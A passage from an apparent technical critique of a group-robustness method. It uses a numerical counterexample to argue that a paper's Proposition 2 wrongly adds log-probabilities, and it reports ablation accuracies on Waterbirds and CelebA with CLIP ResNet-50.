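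Zhu and colleagues argue that this gives the lowest possible error when all groups count equally, but their Proposition 2 adds logarithms of probabilities where it should add the probabilities themselves. Suppose an image has relative probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 under the two landbird groups and 0.1 under each waterbird group. Adding the probabilities gives "landbird" (0.901 against 0.2). Adding their logarithms is equivalent to comparing their products, which gives "waterbird" (0.0009 against 0.01). Because the two methods can disagree, the proposition does not establish the claim, and retraining on the tags has to be judged by its results.

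They also tested the method with each of its two parts removed, using CLIP's ResNet-50. Without the projection that makes the first classifier more biased, worst-group accuracy was 81.6% on Waterbirds and 70.0% on CelebA. With the projection but without the correction for group size, it was 54.4% and 29.4%. With both, it was 84.3% and 91.1%. Better groups thus made a large difference on CelebA, but only when training also corrected for group size.

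PPA could use CLIP's tags in place of its inferred groups, but nobody seems to have tried this. The gain may be small, since even the true group labels raised its worst-group accuracy by only about 2.5 points on Waterbirds and half a point on the other two datasets.
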